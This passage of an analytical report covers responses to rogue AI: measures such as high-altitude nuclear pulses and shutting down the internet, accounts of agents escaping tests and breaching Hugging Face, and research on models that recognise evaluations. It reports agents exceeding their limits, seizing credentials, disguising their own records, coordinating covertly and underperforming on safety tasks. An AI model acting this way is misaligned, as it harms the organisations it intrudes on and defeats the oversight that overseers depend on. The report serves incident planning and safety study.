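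One option is to explode nuclear weapons high above the Earth, so that the electromagnetic pulse damages the electronics below. A single explosion produces a strong pulse over only about 100,000 square kilometres, so covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150 explosions. Nobody knows how much damage they would do, since a windowless building with metal walls cuts the strength of the pulse tenfold, and large data centres may be similarly shielded. The pulses would probably damage power grids more than computers. People might then lose the electricity and communications they need to fight back, while the AI system recovered from backups. Other nuclear powers could also mistake the explosions for the start of a war and retaliate.

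Another option is to shut down the internet. The United States might try to withdraw the routes that carry traffic between networks, but it would need control of nearly all the largest network companies, most of which are probably based abroad. Disabling the system that translates website names into numerical addresses might be easier. Twelve organisations run its central servers, and nine of them are headquartered in the US. But other computers keep copies of the records, so most lookups would keep working for about a day, and a capable AI system could use the numerical addresses directly.

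Cutting physical connections would be more robust, but there are more than 1,000 exchange points and over 600 active or planned undersea cables. Vermeer estimates that disabling the 10 to 20 largest exchanges and some key groups of cables would disrupt most traffic. Private and satellite links would remain. Every version of a shutdown would also cripple banking, public safety and much else without removing the AI system. People would have to find its copies without the internet to coordinate the search.

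The remaining option is to send other AI programs after the rogue system. Some could multiply and use up the computing power it needs, and others could find and delete its copies. Vermeer thinks this is more likely to work than the other two options, and it would do less damage. The defenders could also give their programs whole data centres, whereas the rogue system would have only the machines it could break into. But nobody has built such programs, and they might need so much independence to win that people would lose control of them too. An off switch would help with that, but the rogue system might find it first.

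This pessimism applies to a narrow set of measures, because Vermeer deliberately leaves out local ones, such as cutting the power to a data centre, and any that need lengthy negotiation with other countries. He says local measures would probably be better wherever responders can identify specific targets. The hardware calculation suggests they could often do so, at least for full-size copies of a frontier model, but many of those targets might be abroad. He therefore wants governments and companies to coordinate before a crisis, so that local and national responses can start at once.

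## AI agents that acted outside their limits in 2026

In 2026, agents from several labs got out of their test environments and into other organisations' computers, and people had to respond with whatever plans they had. Nobody has yet had to consider shutting down the internet to stop an AI system. The best-documented case is the July attack on Hugging Face, the model-sharing website, by agents OpenAI was testing. OpenAI, Hugging Face and outside investigators have all published accounts.

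### The warnings before the attack

The trouble began during training, two months before the attack. On 12 May an agent needed a file it could not get, so it left a note asking for the file on a server that supplied agents with software packages. Other agents found notes like this one and added their own. OpenAI had intended these agents to work separately, but they were now using the server as a message board. By 26 May some of them had also used it to reach the public internet.

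According to OpenAI's technical report, an internal team noticed the message board and some of the forbidden internet access at about that time. On 27 June, the day after agents had made themselves administrators of the package server, a security tool raised an alert about unusual activity on the research network. Responders traced it to ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit software flaws, and saw that agents were using the server both as a message board and as a route to other machines. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test.

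People who run a hacking test expect strange network activity, so an alert about it looks like a false alarm. But stopping one test only wastes some computing time and causes a delay. Under the stopping rule for reversible measures with little downside, even a small chance that the agents had got out was enough reason to stop.

OpenAI acted only after the agents' heavy use crashed the package server late on 4 July. Staff repairing it found an administrator account that no person had created. On 5 July they took the server offline, kept its storage as evidence and revoked the agents' credentials. The next day they told JFrog, which makes the server's software, about the flaw. The hacking tests resumed on 7 July, and agents were on the internet again a few minutes after midnight UTC on 8 July.

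The repair had closed the routes that OpenAI knew about, but the agents found another. It had also wiped the message board, but agents built a new one the same day. The model behind most of this activity had been in training while the old board existed, so wiping the server could not remove anything the model had learned from it. After an incident during training, a lab has to ask what the model learned from it before restarting.

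Two groups of staff saw the message board, one in May and one in June, but OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) states that the leaders of the July response did not know about the board or understand why it mattered. It might have helped to have a simple rule that a test stops if it is supposed to be closed and an agent reaches the internet from it, whether or not anyone can see any harm. The lab would also need a single log of such events that the leader of the next response has to read.

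### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI then started ExploitGym runs with tens of thousands of agents. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 of them used the main new message board between 8 and 13 July. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face. Two of the investigators work for METR and the third for Redwood Research.

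Many of these agents had tasks that were probably impossible. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. OpenAI had trained its research model to be persistent, and its agents rarely gave up.

The accounts differ slightly on what the agents wanted. OpenAI's technical report emphasises that they were looking for solutions online, while Wijk and colleagues conclude that they mainly wanted to learn how the test's scorer worked. The agents had already found a way to produce the answers, but they believed the scorer would reject answers obtained by cheating. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check for this, so the attack did not raise their scores. If Wijk and colleagues are right, hiding the answers better would not have prevented the attack.

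On 10 July an agent found 14 working Hugging Face credentials on the public internet and posted them on the board. The next day agents ran their first commands on a Hugging Face server. Within 13 hours they had administrator-level control of several groups of machines. They eventually ran code on 41 servers and downloaded four private collections of the company's source code.

Hugging Face noticed the attack before OpenAI did. The company uses a language model to sort its security alerts, and several alerts together revealed the intrusion. It cut the agents' access on 13 July, according to Dubach, a blogger who summarised the company's later technical account. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, described an attack by autonomous AI agents. The company had reported the attack to law enforcement but did not know whose agents they were or which model they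 used.

By then Hugging Face had closed the flaws, rebuilt the affected machines and begun replacing its credentials. It had also changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week. The attack took place over a weekend, so this change suggests that the alerts had reached responders too slowly.

When Hugging Face first asked commercial AI models to analyse the attackers' logs, the models' safeguards blocked the requests because the logs were full of real attack commands. Few plans would have covered this problem. Hugging Face's engineers switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model they could run on their own machines, and finished the analysis in hours instead of the usual days. The company advises others to have such a model ready before an incident. Labs could also give known responders quick access to a model that will do this work.

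MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *How an OpenAI Agent Breached Hugging Face* reports that the agents rebuilt their access whenever defenders closed one path. But Hugging Face faced them for only about two and a half days, and may have been lucky. Many of the agents' runs ended early on 12 July, and Wijk and colleagues could not establish why.

The damage was limited. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, quotes Hugging Face's finding that the agents reached the content of only five customer datasets, all apparently connected with hacking tests. Hugging Face also found no sign that the agents had altered public models and datasets. However, agents with the same access and a different aim, such as tampering with popular models, could have done far more harm.

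### How OpenAI found its own agents

On 17 July, after reading about the attack, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to find out whether the attackers had obtained OpenAI's data.

OpenAI's own alert came two days later, just after 5 a.m. on a Sunday in San Francisco, where the company is based. It flagged unusual use of the package server's credentials. Agents had turned to OpenAI's internal systems, and they made rapid progress while responders investigated.

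| Time on 19 July (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:03 | OpenAI's security tool raises an alert |
| 14:43 | Agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the security tool itself |
| 15:59 | Agents take control of the machine underneath the package server |
| 16:48 | An agent creates a new administrator account |
| 17:37 | Responders begin stopping the ExploitGym runs |
| 00:55 (20 July) | Responders delete the administrator account |

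Responders therefore took five hours and 34 minutes to begin stopping the runs. OpenAI has since adopted a rule that on-call staff are supposed to pause the activity behind a most-severe alert if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. On 19 July, that would have meant a pause by about 12:33, more than two hours before the agents read the secrets, if the alert had counted as severe enough and responders had known which runs to pause. They connected the alert to ExploitGym only later. OpenAI is building tools that can halt every run of a given type at once.

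The agents had been storing material in an outside account. OpenAI's responders had saved files from that account, and on 20 July they found Hugging Face credentials among them. They called Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of the same credentials after its own break-in. Hugging Face had also found the outside account and the name of OpenAI's server. Each company had held part of the evidence for several days, and they put it together in one conversation.

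OpenAI publicly disclosed the breach of Hugging Face on 21 July, before the list of victims was complete. Clément Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face, said he believed OpenAI had no malicious intent, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. By 30 July, OpenAI had disclosed that the agents had also accessed four other public services (Abdullahi, 2026, *Rogue OpenAI Agent Hit More Than One Target, New Disclosures Show*). OpenAI was right not to wait for a full list before its first announcement, but the victims disclosed later lost at least some days in which they could have checked their own systems.

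Within hours, responders disabled 311 storage areas that agents had used for messages and removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created. By 23 July OpenAI had locked away the research model's weights, and staff reported that every run of that family of models had stopped. On 25 July OpenAI ended all training and use of the model and its derivatives. But on 29 July somebody found another version from the same family, with little traffic, and shut it down. An accurate inventory of runs would have prevented the company from believing for six days that everything was off when it was not.

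All these times come from OpenAI. The outside investigators spent six days at its offices and saw more than a thousand unredacted records of agents' work, but their assignment did not cover the company's response. No independent party has publicly checked how the company handled the alerts, the part of these events that matters most to someone writing a response plan.

### Other incidents and a shared contractor

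Labs found other cases by searching old records. After searching 141,006 past runs, Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured tests, the earliest in April. Neither Anthropic's monitoring nor that of two of the organisations had detected the break-ins.

When a lab hears about an incident elsewhere, one of the easiest responses is to search its own logs for similar incidents. The search depends on the logs still existing and on investigators knowing what to look for, so finding nothing is only moderately reassuring.

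Breaches by models from Anthropic, Meta and Google all began in test environments of Irregular, a contractor that tests AI models for labs. Sharing a specialist makes sense for labs because it knows more about hacking tests than most of their own staff and is less likely to go easy on a model. But a mistake in the contractor's set-up can affect several labs at once, and each may assume that someone else is watching the network.

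A lab's plan should therefore cover tests that run on a contractor's machines. The contract should say who watches the agents, who can stop them at night and how soon the contractor must report a problem. If one customer's agents get out, the contractor should tell its other customers the same day, since they may be using the same faulty setup. Otherwise, competing labs could each spend weeks discovering the same mistake.

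OpenAI took 84 days to tell Australia about a breach, the longest known delay in notification. On 18 June, one of its agents had accessed a portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI did not work out that its agents were attacking outsiders until 20 July, 32 days later. It may have needed some of the remaining 52 days to find the Medicare case among a huge number of records, but it could have sent likely targets a short warning in late July.

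Some agents exceeded their limits without breaking into a system. For example, an OpenAI model designed for long tasks posted publicly on GitHub. Agents also exceeded their limits in the UK AI Security Institute's own test runs, which suggests that commercial haste is not the whole explanation.

The table measures each delay from the agents' first known action in that incident, except where it says otherwise.

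| Incident | Response | Date | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takeover of OpenAI's package server, 26 June | Discovery: an alert about related activity | 27 June | 1 day |
| | Containment: OpenAI takes the server offline | 5 July | 9 days |
| | Notification: OpenAI tells JFrog | 6 July | 10 days |
| Break-in at Hugging Face, 11 July | Containment: Hugging Face cuts the agents' access | 13 July | 2 days |
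| | Disclosure by Hugging Face | 16 July | 5 days |
| | Discovery by OpenAI, which tells Hugging Face | 20 July | 9 days |
| | Disclosure by OpenAI | 21 July | 10 days |
| Access to the Medicare portal, 18 June | Notification: OpenAI tells Australia | 10 September | 84 days |
| Break-ins by Anthropic's models, from April | Disclosure by Anthropic | 30 July | About 3 months or more for the earliest |
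| Escape during OpenAI training, 20 September | Containment: people stop the run | 20 September | About 2 hours after detection, according to a lawsuit |

Hugging Face contained the attack on its systems a week before OpenAI knew that it was responsible. An incident may therefore first become visible on someone else's machines, so a lab needs somebody reading its channel for outside reports at weekends too.

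### Pauses and restarts

After the July attack, OpenAI stopped the test that had gone wrong. In August it also announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for good results) for its newest models intended for release. It moved staff to security and safety work and delayed its largest planned training run. Anthropic halted outside hacking tests and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

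OpenAI set conditions for resuming. During reinforcement learning and tests, software must now read the written reasoning of any model that uses tools and is at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the July attack. For the more capable Astra models, this requirement also covers ordinary tool use inside the company. Lower-risk hacking tests did not restart automatically, and each type of work needs its own approval.

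A manager can check these conditions, but others are vaguer. On 26 August OpenAI wrote that its largest run would wait while it gathered more evidence that its models behaved as intended. The run started on 28 August. Perhaps the evidence was nearly complete by the 26th, but outsiders cannot tell what result would have kept the run on hold. A lab that wants credit for a pause should publish the results it needs to see before resuming.

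OpenAI also reports that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. This is encouraging but weaker than it sounds, because researchers had improved the monitoring software after learning what happened in July, so they knew what behaviour to look for. An alert also helps only if people act on it, and on 27 June staff had looked into one and let the test continue.

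The next known failure came on 20 September, when an agent in a training run got out of its sandbox and contacted an outside chatbot. California, which sued OpenAI on 16 November, claims that the company detected the incident within minutes but that the run continued for another two hours before people intervened, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*. No court has tested the claim. If it is true, responders took about four times as long as the 30-minute rule allows, less than four weeks after OpenAI published the rule. In August the company had said it was still building a system to end tests when staff do not respond.

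By 25 September OpenAI had announced a wider pause on all other training, testing and use of its most capable models with tools, until it was confident that it had enough additional safeguards. OpenAI's report linked the pause to the events of 20 September, while Associated Press linked it to agents that had probed US government websites over the summer. Within days the press also reported that OpenAI had shelved a planned model, GPT-6.1 Astra.

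The pauses show that a lab can stop valuable work when it has to, which sceptics had reason to doubt. OpenAI writes that the August measures came at significant cost and delayed its research. But each pause followed an incident, and the safeguards that resulted from the first did not prevent the escape in September. Similarly, an agent got out on 8 July, a day after the tests resumed. Both times, OpenAI had already fixed the weaknesses it knew about. A more cautious lab would restart with a few agents and the least capable model that could do the job, and wait some weeks before adding more.

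### Faulty tests or faulty models?

People who have studied these incidents disagree about how worrying they are. Some think they were mostly configuration failures. OpenAI describes the July attack as the result of a rare combination of impossible tasks, a very persistent model and messages from other agents. The agents also lacked the safeguards that customers' versions have. Adrien Carreira of Hugging Face told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* argues that the lasting lessons are old ones, such as isolating any system that runs untrusted code and limiting what each credential can do.

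OpenAI has some experimental support for this view. After the attack, it built a test to measure how often a model compromises computer systems outside its task. The rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the instructions and software that surround ChatGPT in normal use.

This matters for customers but helps less inside a lab, where some tests will always run without safeguards. A lab has to switch them off to measure what a model can do at its most dangerous. A hundredfold reduction may also not be enough when there are so many agents. It would have cut the 700 agents that joined the July attack to seven, and it took only one to find the Hugging Face credentials and post them for the rest. OpenAI's test may also make the model look better than it is if the model detects that it is being tested.

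On the other view, the faulty set-up explains how the agents got out but not why they kept going. Some recognised that they were exceeding their task. One wrote that attacking Hugging Face was "arguably unauthorized" but reasoned that it might still lead to the goal. Another hesitated to run code on the company's systems until a fellow agent posted "GO", which it treated as permission. Other agents in the same environment refused to take part, and some tried to stop the transfer of private data. All of them had much the same opportunity, so opportunity alone cannot explain what the attackers did.

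The training records support this conclusion. OpenAI found that during one of the training runs that produced the research model, agents increasingly probed systems outside their task and engaged more often in the more serious kinds of unauthorised communication. In some cases the training had rewarded this behaviour, because an agent that got around a broken task still received credit for finishing it. Better network settings will not remove this understandable fault in the model.

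Wijk and colleagues also found that agents had tried to disguise their own records. In about 7% of the transcripts the investigators evaluated, agents had in places made it look as if they had run a different command, always on a small scale. OpenAI reports that none of the attempts it observed changed the logs that its scorers or monitors ultimately see, and that the agents were mostly trying to fool the automatic scorer and rarely people. The two findings are hard to reconcile fully from the published accounts. Either way, the practical advice for responders is to compare the transcript with a log that no agent can reach.

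There is little sign that the agents wanted power for its own sake or wished anyone harm. But a model that treats other people's computers as a means to a better score is dangerous whatever its motive, and the danger grows as it gets better at hacking. According to The Decoder, METR wants companies to log such incidents systematically and let independent researchers investigate the causes of the worst ones. That seems a sensible way to find out how much of the problem comes from training.

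For the victim, the distinction may not matter much. Schneier asks why prosecutors have not charged OpenAI under US computer crime law, and compares the attack to the Morris worm, an experimental program that spread out of control across the early internet in 1988. He suggests that the same attack by a Chinese company's model would have caused an international crisis. A lab's plan should allow for such a crisis. On 16 July Hugging Face had no way of knowing that the attack came from an American company's test, and a government in its position might have blamed a rival state.

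### Incidents that nobody outside has seen

The public record is probably far from complete. California's complaint says OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing but had publicly reported 27 such incidents. IBTimes UK points out that the higher figure does not mean there were 80 successful attacks. According to Inc. Russia, the complaint also alleges that OpenAI notified dozens of organisations about intrusions by its agents and that most of these cases never became public. Some reportedly involved employees' personal data.

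OpenAI denies that it systematically neglects safety. It says that it investigated the Hugging Face attack in detail and published the results, and that the lawsuit singles out one company for a problem that every large developer has. The last point is fair, because OpenAI has published far more about its failures than the law required, and a lab that investigates less will find fewer incidents.

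If the state's figures are right, about two-thirds of OpenAI's incidents were missing from the public record. The missing ones may well be minor, since a lab eventually has to tell outsiders about a break-in but can keep quiet about an agent that never got far. They could also include ones the company found embarrassing. Either way, nobody can use the disclosed cases to estimate how often agents escape or how quickly labs usually catch them.

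The known cases were also fairly easy to stop, because the agents had to run on machines that OpenAI controlled. Once OpenAI knew about the agents, it could end the attack by stopping their runs. No lab has reported an agent that resisted a sustained effort to shut it down. A response that took more than five hours to begin was good enough in July, but it might not be against a model that used the time to copy itself elsewhere.

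Inc. Russia reports that OpenAI will give outside researchers from METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce access to experimental models, training data and monitoring systems in a pilot programme. Apollo will look for signs of sabotage by models. It can examine only models and training periods agreed in advance, and OpenAI may withhold material to protect security or intellectual property.

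## Experiments on whether models recognise that they are being tested

Most of what a lab knows about a model before release comes from tests, which are useful only if the model behaves roughly as it would elsewhere. Researchers have four main ways of finding out whether a model can tell a test from real use. Each can miss something, and they sometimes produce very different results for the same model.

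### Four ways to measure awareness

The simplest way to measure whether a model recognises tests is to ask it whether a transcript came from one, as Li and colleagues did. They treat the result as an upper limit on unprompted recognition, because a model that can't spot a test when asked is unlikely to do so unprompted. Scores depend a good deal on the wording of the questions, so using the same questions for every model could understate a model's score by up to 0.08. The gap between the best and worst models was only 0.13. The method also assumes that models answer honestly, which nobody has tested.

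Researchers can also search a model's written reasoning for remarks about being tested. This gives only a lower limit on how often the model recognises tests, since it may notice one and not mention it. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness*, a think-tank briefing, cites tests by the UK AI Security Institute in which Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time, up from 72% for its predecessor, but disclosed its awareness in only 2.3% of interactions, down from 11%. A lab that only read the reasoning would have concluded that awareness was falling when the identification rate had risen.

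A model can also change its behaviour without writing down any decision to do so. OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra matched coding tasks, some framed as safety research and others as capabilities work. According to the blogger thezvi in *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, the model met about 10% of the hidden marking criteria under the safety framing and about 16% under the capabilities framing. In most of the sessions where researchers first noticed the problem, the written reasoning contained no obvious decision to underperform. Marcus Williams of OpenAI said there was no evidence that the model was doing this strategically. It may simply have judged the tasks dubious and underperformed rather than refuse them.

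OpenAI measured the gap in behaviour between two settings. The same approach works for evaluation awareness if one setting looks like a test and the other like real use. It measures whether awareness changes behaviour, which is what a lab most needs to know, but closely matched settings are hard to find. If the model also recognises the realistic setting as a test, the researchers are comparing two tests and may wrongly conclude that awareness makes no difference.

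Finally, researchers can examine the numbers a model computes internally while it reads a prompt. They train a probe, a simple statistical classifier, to distinguish the model's internal activity during tests from its activity during ordinary use. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, probes made this distinction for all six models, scoring above 0.7 on the scale that Li and colleagues use. A probe doesn't depend on the model's honesty, but it needs access to the model's internals, which outside testers rarely have. It may also be responding to the style of test prompts rather than to anything like a belief that they are tests.

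Researchers can also suppress the internal activity linked to awareness of being tested and see whether the model behaves worse. If it does, the change may have damaged the model's general abilities. A discussion in *Igor Ivanov's Shortform* suggests comparing the result with other internal changes that reduce performance by the same amount. One participant points out that Anthropic, which has used such methods, did not rerun all its alignment tests with them.

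### From simple challenges to realistic simulations

Google DeepMind's tests from 2025 are now mostly of historical interest, but they show how a lab might use this kind of evidence to argue that a model is safe. In *Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness*, Phuong, Zimmermann and colleagues studied scheming, in which a model covertly pursues a goal its developers do not share. They argued that a model can't do severe harm by scheming unless it has both basic situational awareness and the stealth of a highly skilled human.

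They built five stealth challenges and eleven situational awareness challenges. In one stealth challenge, an assistant was supposed to help people choose between job applicants but secretly steered them towards a less qualified one. People almost always chose correctly without the sabotage, but with it they chose wrongly 35% to 56% of the time. In a typical situational awareness challenge, an agent's own settings prevented it from finishing a task, and it had to work out what was wrong.

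The seven models, which included Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, passed two of the stealth challenges and three of the others. The researchers would have given up their safety argument only for a model that passed at least four of the stealth challenges and nine of the others. They extended their conclusion only to the tested models' immediate successors, so it does not cover the models of late 2026. The argument also holds only if the model tries to pass. The researchers told the models to be stealthy, but a model that recognised the test could fail on purpose, and the lab would count the failure as evidence of safety.

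In September 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for scheming, published a study of training meant to reduce it. The Decoder's *Study cautions that monitoring chains of thought soon may no longer ensure* reports that the training cut deceptive behaviour in o3 and o4-mini from around 13% to 0.4%. But the models often recognised that they were being tested, and the researchers showed that this recognition itself reduced scheming. Some of the improvement may therefore have occurred only because the models recognised the tests.

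The figures usually quoted from this study come from an OpenAI training run in which the model went from mentioning that it was being tested in 2% of cases to 20.6%. A comment on *A toy environment for exploring reasoning about reward* quotes the researchers' explanation that the run was part of o3's training and came before any safety training. The run was meant to make the model more capable, so its awareness of being tested seems to have grown without anyone trying to teach it.

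Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) followed this up in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* with a study of "metagaming", or reasoning about tests, grading and oversight. The online discussion *Models may behave differently in graded episodes a tirade* gives their view that metagaming "does not in itself cause harm". They still think it is important, because a model would need it to get around monitoring or safety training.

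The UK AI Security Institute has tried to build tests that are harder to recognise. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) tested four models as research assistants in a simulated AI lab, where they had opportunities to sabotage safety research. The models were Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, an early version of Claude Opus 4.5, and GPT-5. Another model played the users and made up the tools' responses. To make this convincing, the researchers copied the tools and message patterns of Anthropic's Claude Code.

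The simulation worked well for ordinary tasks based on the institute's own work. When the Claude models compared a simulated session with a real one, the best model picked out the simulation 62% of the time, and most did worse than guessing. The models could still recognise the sabotage scenarios as tests, often because the work was unusually sensitive. More realistic tools can't solve this problem, because testing whether a model would sabotage safety research requires giving it safety research to do.

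The early version of Opus 4.5 mentioned a possible test, without being asked, in 12.7% of cases when it answered directly and in 17.1% when it reasoned first. The figures for Sonnet 4.5 were 26.5% and 36.3%. GPT-5 never mentioned one, but the institute could not see its reasoning, so this is weak evidence that it did not suspect a test. A mention does not necessarily show that a model believed it was being tested, because models often raised the possibility and then carried on as though the situation were real.

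Souly and colleagues found no sabotage by any of the four models. They warn that their scenarios could have missed a model that would sabotage research only when it was highly confident that nobody would catch it.

### Recognising a test and guessing its purpose

*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, November 2026), an OpenAI study, compared six models' behaviour in a safety test with their behaviour in similar situations in real use. Somewhat unexpectedly, all six did worse in the test.

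Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports a comparison of OpenAI's models in a test and in real use. The test measured whether agents respected warnings they came across during a task, and the real cases came from anonymised records of Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. The models' success rates were 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points lower in the test than in the real cases. They mentioned being tested in 57.0% to 83.7% of test cases, but also in 4.6% to 23.5% of real ones.

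Success seemed to depend on what a model thought the test was for. Models succeeded in 61.3% of the attempts in which they correctly guessed that it was about respecting warnings. The rate fell to 22.8% when they thought it was about resisting malicious instructions, presumably because they mistook a genuine warning for an attack. In a further experiment, telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it the right or wrong purpose shifted the results substantially in opposite directions.

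This is good evidence against the assumption that models always behave better when they recognise they are being tested. But it covers only six models and one kind of test, and the test cases only approximately match real ones. The models may also respect warnings in real use because most real warnings are easy to interpret. A lab could not infer from these results that a model looking for a chance to cheat would behave the same way.

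*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) suggests the opposite. peralice gave two Anthropic models a task with a tempting shortcut. When peralice added a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark, Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while the older Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the result very tentative because the work took a couple of days and this comparison used only one environment. If the result holds up, ordinary tests may badly underestimate how often Fable 5.2 cheats.

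### The newest system cards

The system card for Anthropic's Mythos 5.2, the report on tests and safeguards that the lab published with the model, includes a measure of whether the model recognises that it is being tested. An investigator examines the model's internal activity during each simulated audit, and a judge scores how far awareness of being tested shaped what the model did. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43% of Mythos 5.2's transcripts scored at least 6 out of 10, the level at which awareness appears to affect a concrete choice. The figure was 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

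cheema's complaint is that the card gives little or no indication of how the model's behaviour changed, in either direction or size. That seems fair. If awareness shaped a choice in 43% of audits, readers need to know whether it made the model more honest, more cautious or merely more verbose. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model with different safeguards, as thezvi, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, explains, so peralice's result bears on both.

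OpenAI's card for GPT-6.2 Astra says the model showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra did. According to passages quoted by thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the newer model was also better in some tests at evading monitors that read its written reasoning. This combination is worrying because these monitors are one of the main ways to notice that a model has recognised a test.

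### How much a passed test is worth

Some arithmetic shows how much awareness can cost a lab. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a new model is unsafe. The lab has a test that catches an unsafe model 90% of the time, provided the model doesn't recognise it, and safe models always pass. An unsafe model then passes 10% of the time. After a pass, the chance that the model is unsafe is

(0.05 × 0.1) / (0.05 × 0.1 + 0.95) = 0.5%.

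The test has cut the risk to about a tenth of what it was. Suppose instead that an unsafe model recognises the test 80% of the time and then behaves well. It passes every time it recognises the test and a tenth of the time when it doesn't, which is 82% overall. A pass now leaves a 4.1% chance that the model is unsafe, so the lab has learned very little.

| How often an unsafe model recognises the test and behaves well | Chance that it passes | Risk remaining after a pass |
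|---|---|---|
| Never | 10% | 0.5% |
| 20% | 28% | 1.5% |
| 50% | 55% | 2.8% |
| 80% | 82% | 4.1% |
| Always | 100% | 5.0% |

Making the test stricter would hardly help. If it caught 99% of the unsafe models that failed to recognise it, the remaining risk in the 80% case would fall only from 4.14% to 4.05%. A more realistic test that lowered recognition from 80% to 50% would reduce the risk far more, even if it were no stricter.

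Running more tests of the same kind is also a poor substitute. A model would have to pass 12 of them to provide as much reassurance as passing one test that it never recognised, even if its chance of recognising each test were independent of the others. The tests probably share clues, so a model that recognises one will tend to recognise the rest.

These calculations depend on what the model does after recognising a test. If it recognises the test 80% of the time but behaves better in only a quarter of those cases, the 20% row applies and the remaining risk is 1.5%. A lab therefore can't use a recognition rate from a study like Li and colleagues' directly in the formula.

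The formula also leaves out safe models that fail. Suppose 20% of safe models fail because they misunderstand the test, as some of OpenAI's models seem to have done, while unsafe models fail 90% of the time. Then a model that fails has only about a 19% chance of being unsafe. That is nearly four times the original 5%, and enough to justify an investigation, but the lab might spend weeks trying to repair a model that had nothing seriously wrong with it.

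### Is awareness an emergency?

Some people think a lab should stop a release when it finds that a model recognises its safety tests. The calculation partly supports them, because a lab that releases the model after an uninformative pass is relying mostly on what it believed before the test. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) notes that one outside evaluator declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model appeared to recognise the evaluation. The commentary *GPT 6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next* argues that GPT-6 Astra's high awareness and skill at evading monitors make it hard to trust claims that the model is well aligned.

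The main objection to using test awareness as an alarm is that it is now too common. According to Infobae, OpenAI says its models get better at detecting tests with each generation. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reported in June that Chinese models had gone from almost no awareness to close to the level of American ones within a few months. Neo Research, the firm behind that finding, named Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro among the models that can detect tests (Constantin, 2026, *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests*). If recognition alone stopped a release, hardly any lab could release a frontier model. Labs would also have a reason to train their models not to mention tests, which would hide the problem without solving it.

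People who make this objection usually want better tests instead of a halt, and labs do need them. But if all the leading models recognise their tests, the case for each model's safety is weaker than it looks, and that matters even if every competitor has the same problem.

A lab should care mainly about whether a model's behaviour changes when it suspects a test. Under Anthropic's published principles, Claude may say that it suspects a test but should behave consistently whether or not it is being tested. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* cites Knecht and colleagues, who found that reasoning models' statements that they are being tested have little effect on what they do. *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* treats situational awareness as just one of 13 aspects of risk.

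This standard seems right, but it is harder to meet than it sounds. To show that behaviour stays the same, a lab needs to observe the model in situations the model believes are real. There are plenty of these for ordinary programming, but very few for the behaviour that matters most, such as an attempt to sabotage safety research. A model that misbehaves only in rare circumstances could also look consistent for months. Looking for a change in behaviour and finding none gives a lab some evidence, but it doesn't rule a change out.

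A lab should therefore respond to recognition alone with only routine measurement. It should start an emergency response if it has evidence that a model behaves better when it recognises a test the lab has relied on. If the lab can't tell whether behaviour changes, it should set a deadline for finding out.

### A graded response

A lab that finds such evidence has several options short of withdrawing the model, listed here from the cheapest to the most disruptive.

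| Step | What the lab does | What leads to the next step |
|---|---|---|
| Confirm | Repeats the finding with another method and checks whether behaviour changes | The model behaves better in recognised tests, or the lab cannot tell |
| Mark results as unreliable | Lists the affected tests and every decision that relied on them | A release or safeguard depended on one of those tests |
| Retest realistically | Uses cases that resemble the model's actual work | The results get worse, or the model recognises the new tests too |
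| Restrict use | Limits the model's tools, customers or time without supervision | The restrictions do not reduce the risk enough |
| Delay release | Holds the model back, or withdraws it if customers have it | |

The order suits a model that customers already use. A lab can hold back an unreleased model from the start while it runs the new tests.

The lab can confirm the finding quickly by rerunning a few hundred tests with and without a line telling the model that it is being tested, as peralice did on a small scale. It should also try telling the model the test's purpose, since Hsu and Arnesen found that this mattered more. If a behavioural comparison and a measure of internal activity agreed, that would be much stronger evidence than either alone.

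Marking results as unreliable is mostly paperwork, but skipping it could do harm. Suppose a committee let an agent run unsupervised overnight because it passed a test for sabotage. If the testers later stop trusting that test and nobody tells the committee, the agent keeps the permission. To prevent this, the lab needs a record of which decisions relied on which tests.

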